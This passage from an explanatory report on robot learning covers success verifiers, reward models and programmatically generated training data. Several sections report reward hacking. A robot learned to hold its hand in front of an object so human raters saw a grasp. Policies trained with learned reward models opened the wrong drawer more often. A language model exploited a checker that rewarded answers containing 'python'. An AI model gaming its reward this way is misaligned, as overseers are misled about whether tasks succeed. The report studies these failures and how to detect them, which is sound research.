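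In some attempts, the hand presumably lined up with the object by chance, and people's preference for those clips was enough to reinforce the movement. The robot didn't need any notion of the people or the camera. The simulator stored the distance between hand and object, but a single picture doesn't show it directly. A second camera at the side would have exposed the trick, unless the robot then learned a hand position that looked right from both angles.

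### Comparing two pictures of a bin

Google's *QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) shows that a real robot can sometimes check its own work with little human effort. Seven robot arms, each using one camera, learned to pick objects out of bins. They made 580,000 attempts in about 800 robot hours, some at night and at weekends with nobody present.

In early experiments, a script ended an attempt when the gripper was closed, above a set height and still moving up. Later, the policy decided when to stop, but could earn the reward only if the gripper was high enough. The robot then checked whether it had picked something up:

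1. The arm moved out of the camera's view, and the camera took a picture of the bin.
2. The arm tried to drop whatever it was holding into the bin.
3. The camera took a second picture, and a program subtracted one from the other.
4. If the pictures differed by more than a threshold, the attempt counted as a success and earned a reward of 1.

The program doesn't have to recognise any object, because if the gripper was holding something, dropping it visibly changes the scene. The first picture comes after the grasp, so objects the arm has pushed around don't count as a difference.

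The final policy picked up unfamiliar objects in 96% of 714 attempts. Kalashnikov and colleagues checked the 28 recorded failures and found that three were really successes, probably because the program can miss small objects. They don't report a similar check of the recorded successes, so we don't know how often the test accepts a failure. The test also accepts any object, so it would not be good enough for a robot that has to fetch a particular mug.

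### Training a classifier for each task

Most tasks have no such test. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) instead train a separate image classifier for each task. In their system, HIL-SERL, an operator spends about five minutes steering the robot to collect about 200 images in which the task is done and 1,000 in which it isn't. The classifier learns to tell the two apart, and the operator can add images it gets wrong to its training data. While the robot is training, it gets a reward only when the classifier labels the task complete.

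The policy also learns from 20 to 30 demonstrations, and from a person who takes over when the robot gets stuck. Luo and colleagues report 100% success on tasks such as inserting a memory card into a computer and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, but fitting a timing belt took 6. Policies trained only to imitate a similar amount of human data succeeded about half the time.

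The classifiers generally exceeded 95% accuracy on test images, but a classifier that always answered "not done" would have been right 83% of the time, because there were five times as many negative images as positive ones. The robot also gets many chances to benefit from a mistake. If a failed attempt produces 100 images, and the classifier wrongly accepts each with probability 1%, the chance of at least one undeserved reward is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%. Real errors cluster in similar images, so the true figure would be lower. Since the policies did so well, the classifiers must have been reliable in the situations that mattered, perhaps because of the added examples and because demonstrations and corrections kept the robot close to the intended behavior.

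### Asking a vision-language model

A vision-language model takes images and text, so engineers can ask it whether the robot has finished, without collecting images for every task. Wan and colleagues describe several ways to get a score from one. One early method measures how well a camera image matches a written description of the goal. GVL shuffles the frames of a video and has the model estimate how complete the task is in each. TOPReward uses the probability that the model assigns to an affirmative answer when asked whether the robot has finished.

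Vision-language models are convenient judges, but they make serious errors. In work that Wan and colleagues cite, leading models misjudged robot tasks that people find easy, for example by counting a failed attempt to open a drawer as a success. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a policy trained on a simulated assembly task with a vision-language model as its only source of reward. The model's scores rose during training, but the policy never completed the task. The model had given many rewards before the nut was in place, and the policy learned to collect those.

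### Learning to estimate progress

A judge that gives one verdict at the end of a ten-minute task doesn't show which actions helped. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, addresses this with a method called RECAP. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in $\pi^*_{0.6}$, used it to improve a vision-language-action model:

1. The robot attempts a task many times. People label each attempt as a success or a failure, and sometimes take over to correct the robot.
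2. A second network, the value function, learns to predict from the camera images and the instruction how many steps remain until success.
3. A program uses these predictions to estimate whether each recorded action brought success closer than expected.
4. The policy trains on all the recordings, and each action comes with the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". When the robot works, it always receives "positive".

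The reward behind the value function is

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at the last step of a success} \\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the last step of a failure} \\ -1 & \text{at every other step,}\end{cases}$$

where $C_{\text{fail}}$ is a large constant. Amin and colleagues scale the predictions so that 0 means success and −1 is the worst value.

Suppose the longest attempt takes 1,000 steps, so each step has a reward of −0.001. The value function gives −0.40 for a half-folded shirt, meaning about 400 steps to go. If it gives −0.30 after another 50 steps, the robot has saved 50 steps, and its advantage is $-0.05 - 0.30 + 0.40 = 0.05$. If the robot has instead crumpled the shirt and the value is −0.50, the advantage is −0.15. The program compares each advantage with a threshold for the task to decide between "positive" and "negative".

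Data from the robots' own attempts more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on the hardest tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso. The robots succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except the varied laundry. In a separate test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position where the earlier policy often got this wrong. It succeeded 97% of the time after two rounds of 600 attempts each.

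The value function still depends on a human judge, whose verdict it spreads over the thousands of actions that led to it. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that RECAP relies on people for labels, corrections and resets. That reliance also gives some protection against a policy that exploits the value function's errors, because people label the new policy's attempts in each round before the value function trains again. If the robot learned to leave shirts in a state that the value function wrongly scored as folded, the next labels could correct the mistake.

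### How many rewarded attempts are failures?

Suppose a policy succeeds in 10% of its attempts, and a judge accepts 5% of failures and rejects 5% of successes. In 1,000 attempts, the judge accepts 95 of the 100 successes and 45 of the 900 failures. So 45 of the 140 rewarded attempts, or 32%, are failures, although the judge is right 95% of the time.

In general, if $p$ is the policy's true success rate, $f$ the false-positive rate and $m$ the false-negative rate, the share of rewarded attempts that are failures is

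$$\frac{(1-p)f}{(1-p)f + p(1-m)}.$$

| True success rate | Failures among rewarded attempts |
|---|---|
| 1% | 84% |
| 10% | 32% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 90% | 0.6% |

The same judge is therefore much less useful for a policy that rarely succeeds than for one that already works. This is another reason to start from demonstrations, as HIL-SERL and RECAP do. Reducing false positives matters most when successes are rare. At a 10% success rate, lowering the false-positive rate $f$ from 5% to 1% cuts the share of failures among attempts judged successful from 32% to 9%, whereas removing all false negatives cuts it only to 31%.

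### How training makes the errors worse

If the judge's errors were random, a success would still earn an average reward of 0.95 and a failure 0.05. Learning would be slower, but the policy that succeeds most often would still earn the most reward. Real judges tend to mistake particular kinds of failure for success, so a policy that fails in those ways may earn more than one that succeeds more often.

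Suppose all 45 false positives come from one mistake, such as opening the wrong drawer. The policy makes this mistake in 50 of 1,000 attempts, and the judge accepts it 90% of the time. The overall false-positive rate is still 5%, but opening the wrong drawer earns almost as much reward on average as opening the right one.

Many training methods keep the new policy close to the starting policy $\pi_0$. In the ideal case, they make each attempt $\tau$ more probable according to its reward $r$:

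$$\pi(\tau) \;\propto\; \pi_0(\tau)\,\exp\!\big(r(\tau)/\beta\big).$$

The constant $\beta$ determines how far the policy may move. If it makes a rewarded attempt ten times as probable relative to an unrewarded one, the success rate rises from 10% to 42%, and the wrong-drawer rate rises from 5% to 20%. The same judge now accepts 34% of failures instead of 5%, because training has made the policy produce fewer of the failures that the judge rejects and more of those it accepts.

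*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026; a different team from HIL-SERL's) measured this effect with two recent reward models for robots, Robometer and RoboReward-8B. A simulated arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, and the reward models received only camera images and the instruction. The researchers trained policies on each reward model and, for comparison, on the simulator's record of whether the task was complete. They then ran some of the policies on a real arm without further training.

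| Source of reward | Right drawer, simulated | Wrong drawer, simulated | Right drawer, real | Wrong drawer, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

With Robometer, a team that tracked only the success rate would have seen an improvement and missed the rise in wrong-drawer failures. RoboReward-8B had a similar effect in simulation, raising success by 5.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 11.6. The real-world results come from 120 attempts per row, so the exact size of the effect there is uncertain, but the increase in wrong-drawer failures is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

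Testing Robometer beforehand would not have revealed the problem either. Given a random success and a random failure from the starting policy's attempts, Robometer scores the success higher 85% of the time. When the failure involves the wrong drawer, this drops to 54%, barely better than chance. The overall figure is high because only about one failure in six involved the wrong drawer, and most of the others made so little progress that they were easy to recognise.

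*CriticHack* proposes a test that needs only the starting policy's attempts. A type of failure should become more frequent with training if its average score is higher than that of the attempts it can replace. In a second task, the arm had to stack a particular cube, and the researchers predicted which of three arrangements would lead it to stack the wrong one more often. Training on Robometer raised wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement but did not raise them in the other two.

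The starting policy already failed in these ways, so it didn't have to discover them. A judge's error does less harm if the policy can't find it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on training language models, reports that the share of problems solved on the first try fell from 85.6% to 0.6% when the checker wrongly rewarded answers that contained "python". When the checker rewarded answers that opened with "Certainly", the share levelled off at 64.3%. The model did not exploit a false positive that occurred only half the time, because the advantage was too small.

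### Four families of verifier

Wan and colleagues count people as verifiers too, and sort all verifiers into four families by where the judgment comes from. They compare the families on availability and credibility. Availability covers how few resources a verdict takes, how early it arrives and how often one can get it. Credibility is how reliably a high score indicates success at the task.

| Family | Source of the verdict | Availability | Main threat to credibility |
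|---|---|---|---|
| Human | A person who scores, compares or takes over | Expensive and infrequent | People disagree or misjudge what they see |
| Rule-based and formal | Conditions written in advance | Cheap once the state is known | The rule or the estimated state is wrong |
| Learned and pretrained | A neural network that judges behavior | Cheap, and possible at every moment | Unfamiliar situations |
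| Model-intrinsic | Signals inside the policy or its world model, such as uncertainty | Almost free | The signal describes the model, not the task |

A model-intrinsic verifier might stop the robot when the policy's successive predictions contradict each other. This can catch erratic movement, but a policy that confidently opens the wrong drawer would pass. In *No Free Checker*, Wan and colleagues conclude that more readily available verifiers are less credible.

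They also describe three ways to validate a verifier. The most common is to measure how often it agrees with human labels on a fixed set of attempts. Published rates often lack a margin of error, which matters because some test sets contain only about a hundred clips. If a verifier agrees with people on 90 of 100 clips, its true rate could plausibly be between 83% and 94%. The rate also applies only to material similar to the test set. One verifier was eight percentage points less accurate on videos generated by a world model than on recordings of the same tasks.

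A more relevant measure is the quality of the policy trained with the verifier, but researchers rarely report it because it requires a training run for every verifier. The third approach is to search for behavior that the verifier wrongly accepts. This search matters most for verifiers that provide rewards or decide during operation whether an action is safe, because one small region of wrong scores can cause harm. Errors matter less in a verifier that only filters old recordings, because nothing is searching for them.

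Wan and colleagues recommend reporting nine metrics, including separate rates for false positives and false negatives, and the verifier's error before and after training. Another metric compares the verifier used in training with a panel of others that the policy never trained on:

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{panel}}}{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}.$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ is the improvement in the training verifier's score, and $\Delta_{\text{panel}}$ is the improvement in the panel's score. If the first is 20 points and the second is 5, only a quarter of the gain appears in the panel's score.

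The survey, whose search for papers ended in July 2026, found that robotics had hardly measured how far policies can exploit learned verifiers. *CriticHack* has since measured this, and its results also show that a panel helps only if its members don't miss the same errors as the training verifier. Training on RoboReward-8B raised policies' Robometer scores by 0.057, and training on the simulator's record raised them by 0.062. If Robometer had served as the panel, its scores would have shown almost no difference between the two groups, although the policies trained on RoboReward-8B opened the wrong drawer much more often.

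### Does credibility have to fall as availability rises?

The general-purpose reward models Robometer and RoboReward-8B fit the pattern well. They can score many tasks from images and an instruction, without a person, but both reward a robot for choosing the wrong drawer. RECAP also fits, since it gets frequent feedback from a network but still needs people to judge the outcomes.

More expensive ways of judging success tend to be more credible, but the clearest exception is a case where people judged whether a robot had grasped a ball. Human judgment was the most expensive method, yet people rewarded the robot for putting its hand in front of the ball because this looked like a grasp from their only camera view. Human judgment doesn't add credibility if the person can't see what matters.

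QT-Opt is an exception among methods whose success tests take few resources to run. Its picture test ran without supervision on hundreds of thousands of real attempts and produced a policy that worked on new objects, but the result came only at the end of each attempt. HIL-SERL's classifiers also take few resources to run and can check every image, and policies trained with them did very well. They look like the best counterexample, although a person stood by during training and could steer the robot away from trouble.

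*CriticHack* keeps a learned judge of success but uses the simulator to redraw each attempt with the objects that the instruction doesn't mention back in their original places. An arm that has opened the wrong drawer then appears to have achieved nothing. With Robometer scoring the redrawn images, simulated success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9. On the real arm, the resulting policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of attempts, compared with 24.2% for ordinary Robometer training. The method makes the judge more credible without human labels and requires little beyond extra rendering. But redrawing the scene requires the simulator's state, so it is harder for a robot that trains in a real kitchen.

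The trade-off therefore seems to be only a tendency, and the exceptions suggest that it doesn't account for how widely a test applies. QT-Opt's test works for grasping any object from a bin, while each HIL-SERL classifier is limited to one task and a particular camera setup. At five minutes per classifier, a household robot with 1,000 tasks would need more than 80 hours of image collection, and perhaps more in another kitchen, where the same finished task looks different.

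## Generating training data by program

In a simulator, a program can judge whether a task is done without anyone first collecting images, and a program can also attempt the task. Programmatic data collection uses scripts, planners or code-writing models to produce training episodes, with little human control of the robot. A policy then learns to imitate the successful episodes. In Aggarwal and Welleck's gift-box experiment, for example, programs with access to the simulator's state made the recordings that trained a camera-based policy.

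A script already contains a way of doing the task, so it needs a success test but no reward function. In reinforcement learning in simulation, the policy makes the attempts itself and improves through rewards. *Visual Sim-to-Real at Scale for Humanoid Loco-Manipulation* trains a humanoid to walk and handle objects this way, using up to 64 graphics processors. In teleoperation, a person steers the robot through every recording.

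*GRAIL* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the physics simulator with video generation, using learned world models to generate humanoid movements. Such a model can produce a convincing video in which a hand lifts a mug without quite touching it. A physics simulator also makes errors, but it calculates whether the fingers hold the mug.

### The generate-and-filter loop

Most systems repeat the same few steps. For the mug and the shelf, they are:

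1. The program proposes a scene, for example by drawing a random position for the mug, a lamp and a table texture.
2. It produces a motion for the arm, using the mug's exact position.
3. It runs the motion in the simulator and records the camera images, joint angles and commands.
4. It applies the success test and keeps the recording only if the mug is on the shelf.

The second and fourth steps use the simulator's state, but the policy later trained on the recordings receives only the images and joint angles. The script is therefore a privileged teacher, like those used to train ANYmal to walk.

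With the filter, the script can be quite bad at the task. A script that succeeds in a quarter of its attempts needs four attempts per recording on average, which takes more computing time but no human effort. A person who failed that often would have to put the mug back by hand each time.

### MimicGen

The best-known version of the loop is MimicGen, which Mandlekar and colleagues published in 2023. It starts from a few human demonstrations and adapts them to new scenes:

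1. A person demonstrates the task, and the program cuts the demonstration into segments, each tied to one object. Reaching for the mug and gripping it belongs to the mug, and lowering it onto the board belongs to the shelf.
2. The program draws a new scene with the mug and shelf in other places.
3. It moves each segment along with its object, as if the hand's path were glued to the mug or the shelf.
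4. It connects the segments with simple movements and runs the result in the simulator.
5. It keeps the recording if the success test passes.

The third step uses a formula for poses. Let $M$ be the mug's position and orientation in the human demonstration, $M'$ its pose in the new scene, and $H_t$ the pose of the demonstrated hand at time $t$. The program calculates the new hand pose $H'_t$ as

$$H'_t = M' M^{-1} H_t.$$

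The formula, read from right to left, takes the demonstrated hand pose, expresses it relative to the old mug, and attaches it to the new mug. Suppose the mug stood at (50, 10) on the table, in centimetres, and the hand gripped it at (58, 10), 8 cm away on the handle side. In the new scene, the mug stands at (40, 30) and is rotated a quarter turn anticlockwise. The hand should then be 8 cm away in the rotated direction, at (40, 38).

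The formula does not account for whether the arm can reach the new pose, whether a bottle is in the way, or whether the new mug has a smaller handle. Running the motion in the simulator tests whether it works despite these changes. A related method, DemoGen, transforms the demonstration and the recorded point clouds without running a simulation. This takes less computation but leaves the altered movement untested.

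According to a comparison in *MolmoB0T*, MimicGen produced more than 50,000 recordings across 18 simulated tasks. Its successor DexMimicGen extended the method to robots with two dexterous hands, but the robots still stood in one place.

### Moving the table to the robot

Generating data for humanoids is harder because they have to keep their balance. A gripper path that worked in one place may make the robot fall over in another, and a robot that walks to the table may stop a few centimetres from the planned spot. *HumanoidMimicGen* (2026) tests planning methods for these problems on nine simulated tasks, each with a yes-or-no success condition.

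*Zero-HLM* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) corrects a robot's positioning errors by moving the scene, which is possible only in a simulator. If the robot stops 4 cm too far to the left, the program moves the table and everything on it 4 cm to the left and runs the attempt again. It also shifts individual objects to correct for small errors of the hand. The corrected attempt still has to pass all the tests, so the recorded movement works in the adjusted scene. In one test, 61% of attempts succeeded with all the corrections, compared with 16% when the program couldn't move the scene to match the robot's position.

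The program started with 45 demonstrations, 15 for each of three tasks, which people had recorded by controlling the simulated robot, and turned them into 4,800 successful recordings. Depending on the task, between 25% and 34% of attempts succeeded, and most failures occurred during grasping. Producing 50 recordings by teleoperating the real robot took 1.8 times as long on average as generating them with the program. This modest advantage came after an AI agent had spent more than seven hours building the simulated room and objects. The advantage grows with the size of the dataset because the agent has to build the room only once.

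Newer systems need even less human input. *DexAgent* (2026) starts from one video of a person doing the task and converts it into a robot movement. It then varies the starting positions and runs every variation through the same checks as the original. *DREAM* (2026) uses a planner to produce the source movements in a simulated copy of the workspace, then multiplies them as MimicGen does.

### Planners as demonstrators

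A motion planner is a program that calculates a path to a target pose, often one that avoids collisions. With exact object positions, it can do a whole task without any human example. *MolmoB0T* relies entirely on such planners. To put a mug in a bowl, its program works as follows:

1. It loads a large set of previously calculated grasps for the mug and ranks them, for instance by how close they are to the gripper.
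2. It discards grasps in which the gripper would collide with something or that the arm cannot reach.
3. It moves the arm through a fixed series of phases: approach, grasp, lift, move above the bowl, lower, release and withdraw.
4. If the mug slips out, it starts again from the first phase, up to three times.

The program also adds small random errors to the arm's commands, so the recordings include positions slightly off the ideal path and the movements that correct them. During training, frames from the retries count three times as much as ordinary frames. Both measures provide more training in recovering from errors, which a good teacher rarely demonstrates and which ANYmal's student therefore learned by practising for itself.

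The team used 100 graphics processors, each of which produced about 260 successful recordings per hour. At the quoted price of one to two cents per recording, generating all 1.7 million would cost \$17,000 to \$34,000. The team estimates that one processor yields about 2.6 times as much robot experience per hour of work as one teleoperator, so most of the benefit comes from processors being cheap and easy to rent by the hundred.

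A planner that reads the mug's position never has to look for the mug, so its recordings contain no examples of searching. *MolmoB0T* largely avoids contradictory examples by rejecting camera positions from which the gripper or the relevant objects are not visible. The policy can then usually see what the planner knew, but it gets little practice with hidden objects.

### Language models that write the tasks

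With a planner in place, people still have to invent tasks, build scenes and write success tests. GenSim and RoboGen, both published at conferences in 2024, used language models to do this work.

In GenSim, the model writes a tabletop task as a short program that creates the objects and lists where each should end up. A scripted arm can use this list to move the objects, and the simulator can use it to check the result. RoboGen covers more of the process. The model proposes a skill a robot could learn with a given object, describes a suitable scene, and divides the task into steps. For each step, it chooses a method such as motion planning or reinforcement learning. If it chooses reinforcement learning, it also writes the reward.

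These systems make it easy to create many tasks, but the tasks are limited to those a language model generates and a simulator can represent. If the model writes both the task and its test, the same mistake can affect both, as with the reward systems that write their own metrics.

Frontier models can now produce the movements too, though not yet very efficiently. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra their human demonstrations and full access to the simulator's state. The model took five hours to generate 50 successful recordings of a humanoid putting a banana in a basket, while their own program took about half an hour. The model never succeeded at the task that required closing a cabinet door with a foot.

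### How the filter distorts the data

Suppose a program places the mug in the near half of a table in 1,000 attempts and in the far half in another 1,000. It succeeds 90% of the time in the near half and 30% of the time in the far half, where the arm is almost fully stretched. The filter keeps only the successful recordings, 900 near and 300 far, so 75% of the training data comes from the near half even though the scenes were split evenly.

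In general, if a fraction $p_i$ of the proposed scenes is of type $i$ and the program succeeds in a fraction $s_i$ of them, the share of that type in the kept data is

$$q_i = \frac{p_i s_i}{\sum_j p_j s_j}.$$

The data therefore contains the fewest examples of the situations where the script failed most often. These situations may also be hard for the policy, which would then need more examples of them.

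Retries reduce the distortion. If the arm may retry up to three times in the same scene, and each try has the same chance of success, it succeeds in almost every near scene and in 76% of the far ones ($1 - 0.7^4$). The kept data is then 57% near and 43% far. A program can also keep generating far scenes until it has enough recordings of them, which takes about 3.3 attempts per recording without retries. Counting each far recording three times during training has a similar effect on the balance but adds no new examples.

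None of these remedies adds examples of scenes where the script always fails. For example, the 30% of far attempts that succeed might all be ones where the mug's handle points towards the robot. Collecting more of them would balance the data between the two halves of the table but still leave out every far mug with its handle turned away. To notice this gap, somebody has to compare the proposed scenes with the kept ones on more than position, which is easy in a simulator because the program can record both.

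A policy can fail in situations missing from its training data. Yang and colleagues trained a policy on 25 simulated recordings, all with the banana in the upper part of a table. On the real robot, it succeeded in four of five attempts with the banana there and in none of five with the banana in the lower part. A moderate imbalance is probably less harmful in a very large dataset, since a situation that appears in only a quarter of one million recordings still has 250,000 examples.

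*MolmoB0T* reports a similar case with real doors. The policy grasped the handle in all three attempts at a door whose handle position was common in its training data, but in only one of six attempts across two doors with handles on the right, which were rarer in the data. The team doesn't report whether the filter removed such doors or the simulated houses contained few of them. Hardware faults also affected several attempts.

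The filter can also distort the test. *RFW-W* (2026), a paper on generating simulated objects, tests its policies only in scenes that an expert could solve. This excludes impossible scenes, but it may also exclude possible ones that the expert failed to solve. A policy could score 90% on the remaining scenes and still fail in most of the excluded ones. *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) instead checks that objects are far enough apart for the task to be feasible, which depends less on any one demonstrator's skill.

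### Tests on real robots in 2026

*MolmoB0T* tested whether a policy trained without real-robot data could put objects into or onto containers in four real rooms. The policy succeeded in 79.2% of 120 attempts, compared with 39.2% for $\pi_{0.5}$, which had trained on more than 10,000 hours of real data.

In *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors*, Wang, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) trained a world-action model, a policy that predicts future camera images together with the robot's actions. A planner guided by pretrained models produced about 800 demonstrations for each of four tasks: lifting a banana, lifting a brick, opening a drawer, and putting a strawberry in a bowl.

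*OASIS* (Yu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used only part of the loop. People controlled a simulated humanoid through a virtual-reality headset, and a program then rendered each movement 20 times with different textures, lighting and camera positions. The tasks were putting a cup in a box, lifting a basket and placing a cup, wiping a monitor, and kneeling to wipe under a table.

| Work | Simulated training data | Success with simulated data | Success with real data | Real attempts per policy |
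|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MolmoB0T* | 1.7 million recordings, about 1.5 million of them with this arm | 79.2% | 39.2% ($\pi_{0.5}$) | 120 |
| Wang and colleagues | About 800 recordings per task | 35% | 25% (50 demonstrations per task) | 40 |
| Yu and colleagues | 50 movements per task, each rendered 20 times | 82.5% | 80% (50 demonstrations per task) | 40 |
| Yang and colleagues | 800 recordings per task | 66.7% | 46.7% (100 demonstrations per task) | 60 |

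The results with real data come from quite different baselines, so the rows can't be ranked against each other. Wang and colleagues' policy succeeded 14 times and the one trained on real demonstrations 10 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two policies also had different designs, and Wang and colleagues present the comparison only as a practical reference. They call their work an early result, but it shows that a world-action model can transfer, which they believe nobody had shown before. Training took a lot of computing, about three days on 40 high-end graphics processors, and the robot still put a strawberry in a bowl in only two of ten attempts.

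Yu and colleagues write that simulated data did better than real data on most tasks. In their detailed results, simulated data was ahead on two tasks, level on one and behind on one, with 33 successes in total against 32 for real data, so it is fairer to call the two equally good. Varied rendering had a much larger effect. Without visual variation, the policies succeeded in only 2 of 40 attempts, and leaving out varied lighting alone reduced the total from 33 to 12. With 5 renderings per movement instead of 20, the success rate was 38%.

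Yang and colleagues found that 100 recordings per task from either source gave almost the same success rates, 43.3% for simulated data and 46.7% for real data. Simulated data did better only when they increased it to 800 recordings per task, which the program could generate without a person at the controls. They also moved the robot's starting point and the objects to places that the real demonstrations had not covered. Policies trained on simulated recordings of those places succeeded in 69% of 100 attempts, compared with 23% for policies trained on the original real demonstrations. Using real data instead would have required new demonstrations for every change.

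In all four cases, the policies described as using "only simulated data" use networks that had already learned from large collections of images or video. Yang and colleagues start from GR00T N1.7, a general robot model, and an earlier version of GR00T was trained on a mixture that included data from teleoperated robots. Their policies needed no real demonstrations of the three tasks, but this doesn't show that they needed no real robot data at all.

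### How much of *MolmoB0T*'s lead comes from its data?

The lead over $\pi_{0.5}$ is far too large to be chance, but the two policies differ in design as well as data. The team therefore trained a second policy on the generated recordings, using the same architecture as $\pi_0$, the predecessor of $\pi_{0.5}$. It succeeded in 46.7% of attempts, while $\pi_0$ itself, trained on real data, succeeded in 9.2%. This is good evidence that the generated data was better suited to the test.

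Part of the reason is camera placement. $\pi_{0.5}$ had learned mostly from cameras looking over the robot's left or right shoulder, while the generated recordings used cameras all around the table. In the kitchen, where the camera was in the familiar position, *MolmoB0T*'s policy succeeded 21 times out of 30 and $\pi_{0.5}$ 19 times. In the bedroom, they succeeded 26 and 3 times. The policy trained on real data is therefore much more capable than its average suggests, as long as the camera is in a familiar position. Working from any camera position is still an advantage, and programs can easily generate the training data for it.

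The team also varied the training data for picking up objects. Performance on the real arm improved steadily as the number of recordings rose from 10,000 to 50,000. Increasing the classes of object from 10 to 100 helped in simulation but soon stopped helping in reality, and adding more simulated houses made little difference in either setting. For this task, varied shapes and movements seem to matter more than varied rooms. However, each real test had only 30 attempts, and a task that depends more on recognising objects might need more variety.

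Some demonstrations on real hardware don't test whether a policy transfers. In *RFW-W*, the policy ran in the simulator, and the real robot then replayed the recorded movements without camera feedback. This shows that the robot can physically perform the movements, but it would miss a mug that had been moved by 5 cm.

### Running the loop on a real robot

A real robot can generate its own data if it can restore the scene and check the result. Google's QT-Opt could do both because its task was to pick objects out of a bin. The robot dropped each object back into the bin to prepare for the next attempt, and compared two pictures of the bin to check whether the gripper had held anything. Telrandhe and Sharma's robot arm restored its scene by using a second policy to bring the cube back.

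Each step of the loop is harder on a real robot than in a simulator. A scripted arm needs an estimate of the mug's position, so its errors depend on the camera. The robot also can't choose a random scene, because each attempt begins wherever the last one left the mug. The filter makes mistakes too, because it has to detect success from sensor readings.

Objects that end up out of reach limit how long the robot can work alone. If each attempt has a 2% chance of knocking the mug out of the arm's reach, the robot runs for an average of 50 attempts before somebody has to help, or 40 minutes at 48 seconds per attempt. To have an even chance of working through an eight-hour night, or 600 attempts, it would need to reduce the risk to about 0.1%. The sloping sides of a bin reduce the risk this far for grasping, but objects can fall off a kitchen counter.

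Automatic collection therefore suits tasks that the robot can undo and check easily. Moving a mug on and off a low shelf might qualify, but cracking an egg does not.

### What generated data leaves out

The loop can keep or discard a recording only if somebody has written the success test. "Tidy the kitchen" has no such test, so a program can generate thousands of kitchen scenes but cannot determine which attempts to keep. If a test is incomplete, the policy learns from flawed demonstrations, such as ones that leave the mug rocking on the edge of the shelf.

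A yes-or-no test also gives smooth and clumsy movements the same result, so some programs score the recordings as well. Wan and colleagues describe one, RINSE, that measures how smooth a movement is and how closely it resembles a smoothed version of itself. These scores can be used to remove jerky demonstrations, but they don't identify smooth movements that were poor choices.

Soft materials are largely missing from this work. *MolmoB0T* covers only rigid objects and objects with hinges or slides, and its team expects cloth and contact-rich tasks to be difficult. All 138 objects in Hickok's benchmark are rigid. Aggarwal and Welleck's collection includes a towel-folding task, which shows that simulators can represent a towel but not that a policy trained on simulated towels can fold a real one.

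The mess that people make is harder to define. A program usually places objects at random where they don't collide, whereas people stack bowls, leave spoons in mugs and put a laptop on the cutting board. *MolmoB0T*'s real-world tests included 12 attempts with deliberate clutter, six in the kitchen and six in the bedroom. Its policy and $\pi_{0.5}$ each succeeded in six of the 12, even though the generated data had given *MolmoB0T*'s policy a large lead overall. Twelve attempts are too few to draw a firm conclusion, especially since *MolmoB0T*'s policy failed every attempt in the kitchen and succeeded in every one in the bedroom.

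People also move while the robot is working. *MATE* (2026) trained a humanoid, without real demonstrations, to fetch a bottle that a simulated partner had put down, and then tested it with a human partner who varied the place and timing. It succeeded in nine of ten simulated attempts and seven of ten real ones. But the person had a fixed role and put the bottle down before the robot approached it, which is much more orderly than someone reaching across the robot while it works.

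The *MolmoB0T* team wants generated data to supply the interactions that are easy to simulate, so that people can spend their time recording the ones that no script can perform. They don't claim that it can replace all other data, and they expect that a reliable robot may also need data from the place where it will work, including its own failures there.

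## Training on real robots' own data instead

Engineers can also skip the simulator and record training data on real robots, using the same kinds of cameras and joint sensors that the finished policy will use. The recordings include the effects of real friction and camera faults, so engineers don't have to simulate them. People give the goal in ordinary language, such as "put the mug on the shelf", instead of writing a condition on the state. Roboticist Eric Jang (2021) pointed out on his blog that a laboratory can also add variety by using whatever object is nearby, such as a squishy toy, while a simulator needs a model of each object and a furnished scene to put it in.

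The drawback of training on real robots' data is the human labour. According to the abstract of Levine's 2026 talk, *Robotic Learning with Autonomous Data*, most robot learning systems still rely mainly on demonstrations. People usually record these by teleoperation. *SkillWeaver* (2026) notes that this requires robots, operators, repeated resets, calibration and maintenance.

### How a vision-language-action model learns

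A vision-language-action model learns by imitation. If $o_t$ is the current observation, $\ell$ the instruction and $a_{t:t+H}$ the next stretch of recorded commands, training looks for the network weights $\theta$ that make the recorded commands as probable as possible:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_t, \ell)\big].$$

There is no reward in this formula. Physical Intelligence describes the whole procedure for one such model in *π0.5* (2025):

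1. The engineers start with a vision-language model that has learned from images and text on the web. It can recognise a mug but has never controlled a motor.
2. A program turns recorded movements into tokens, the units in which language models process text. The model learns to predict the next token of a movement as it would predict the next word of a sentence. It also trains on web data, such as image captions and questions about pictures.
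3. People label the steps of longer tasks. For "clean the bedroom", these might include "pick up pillow". The model learns to predict the current step as well as the movement.
4. The engineers add a smaller network, the action expert, which outputs continuous movements, because generating them token by token is too slow for real-time control.

The action expert learns by flow matching. The training program blends recorded commands with random noise, and the network learns which direction leads from the blend back to the recorded commands. On the robot, the network starts from pure noise and reaches a usable movement in ten small steps. Flow matching lets the network represent several good movements for the same situation. A network trained to minimise squared error would average them, like the student that reached between two drawer handles.

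In use, the model first writes a step $\hat\ell$ for itself and then produces the movement for that step:

$$\pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H}, \hat\ell \mid o_t, \ell) = \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_t, \hat\ell)\;\pi_\theta(\hat\ell \mid o_t, \ell).$$

The original instruction affects the movement only through the step the model writes. If the model writes "pick up the plate" when it should write "pick up the mug", the arm reaches for the plate.

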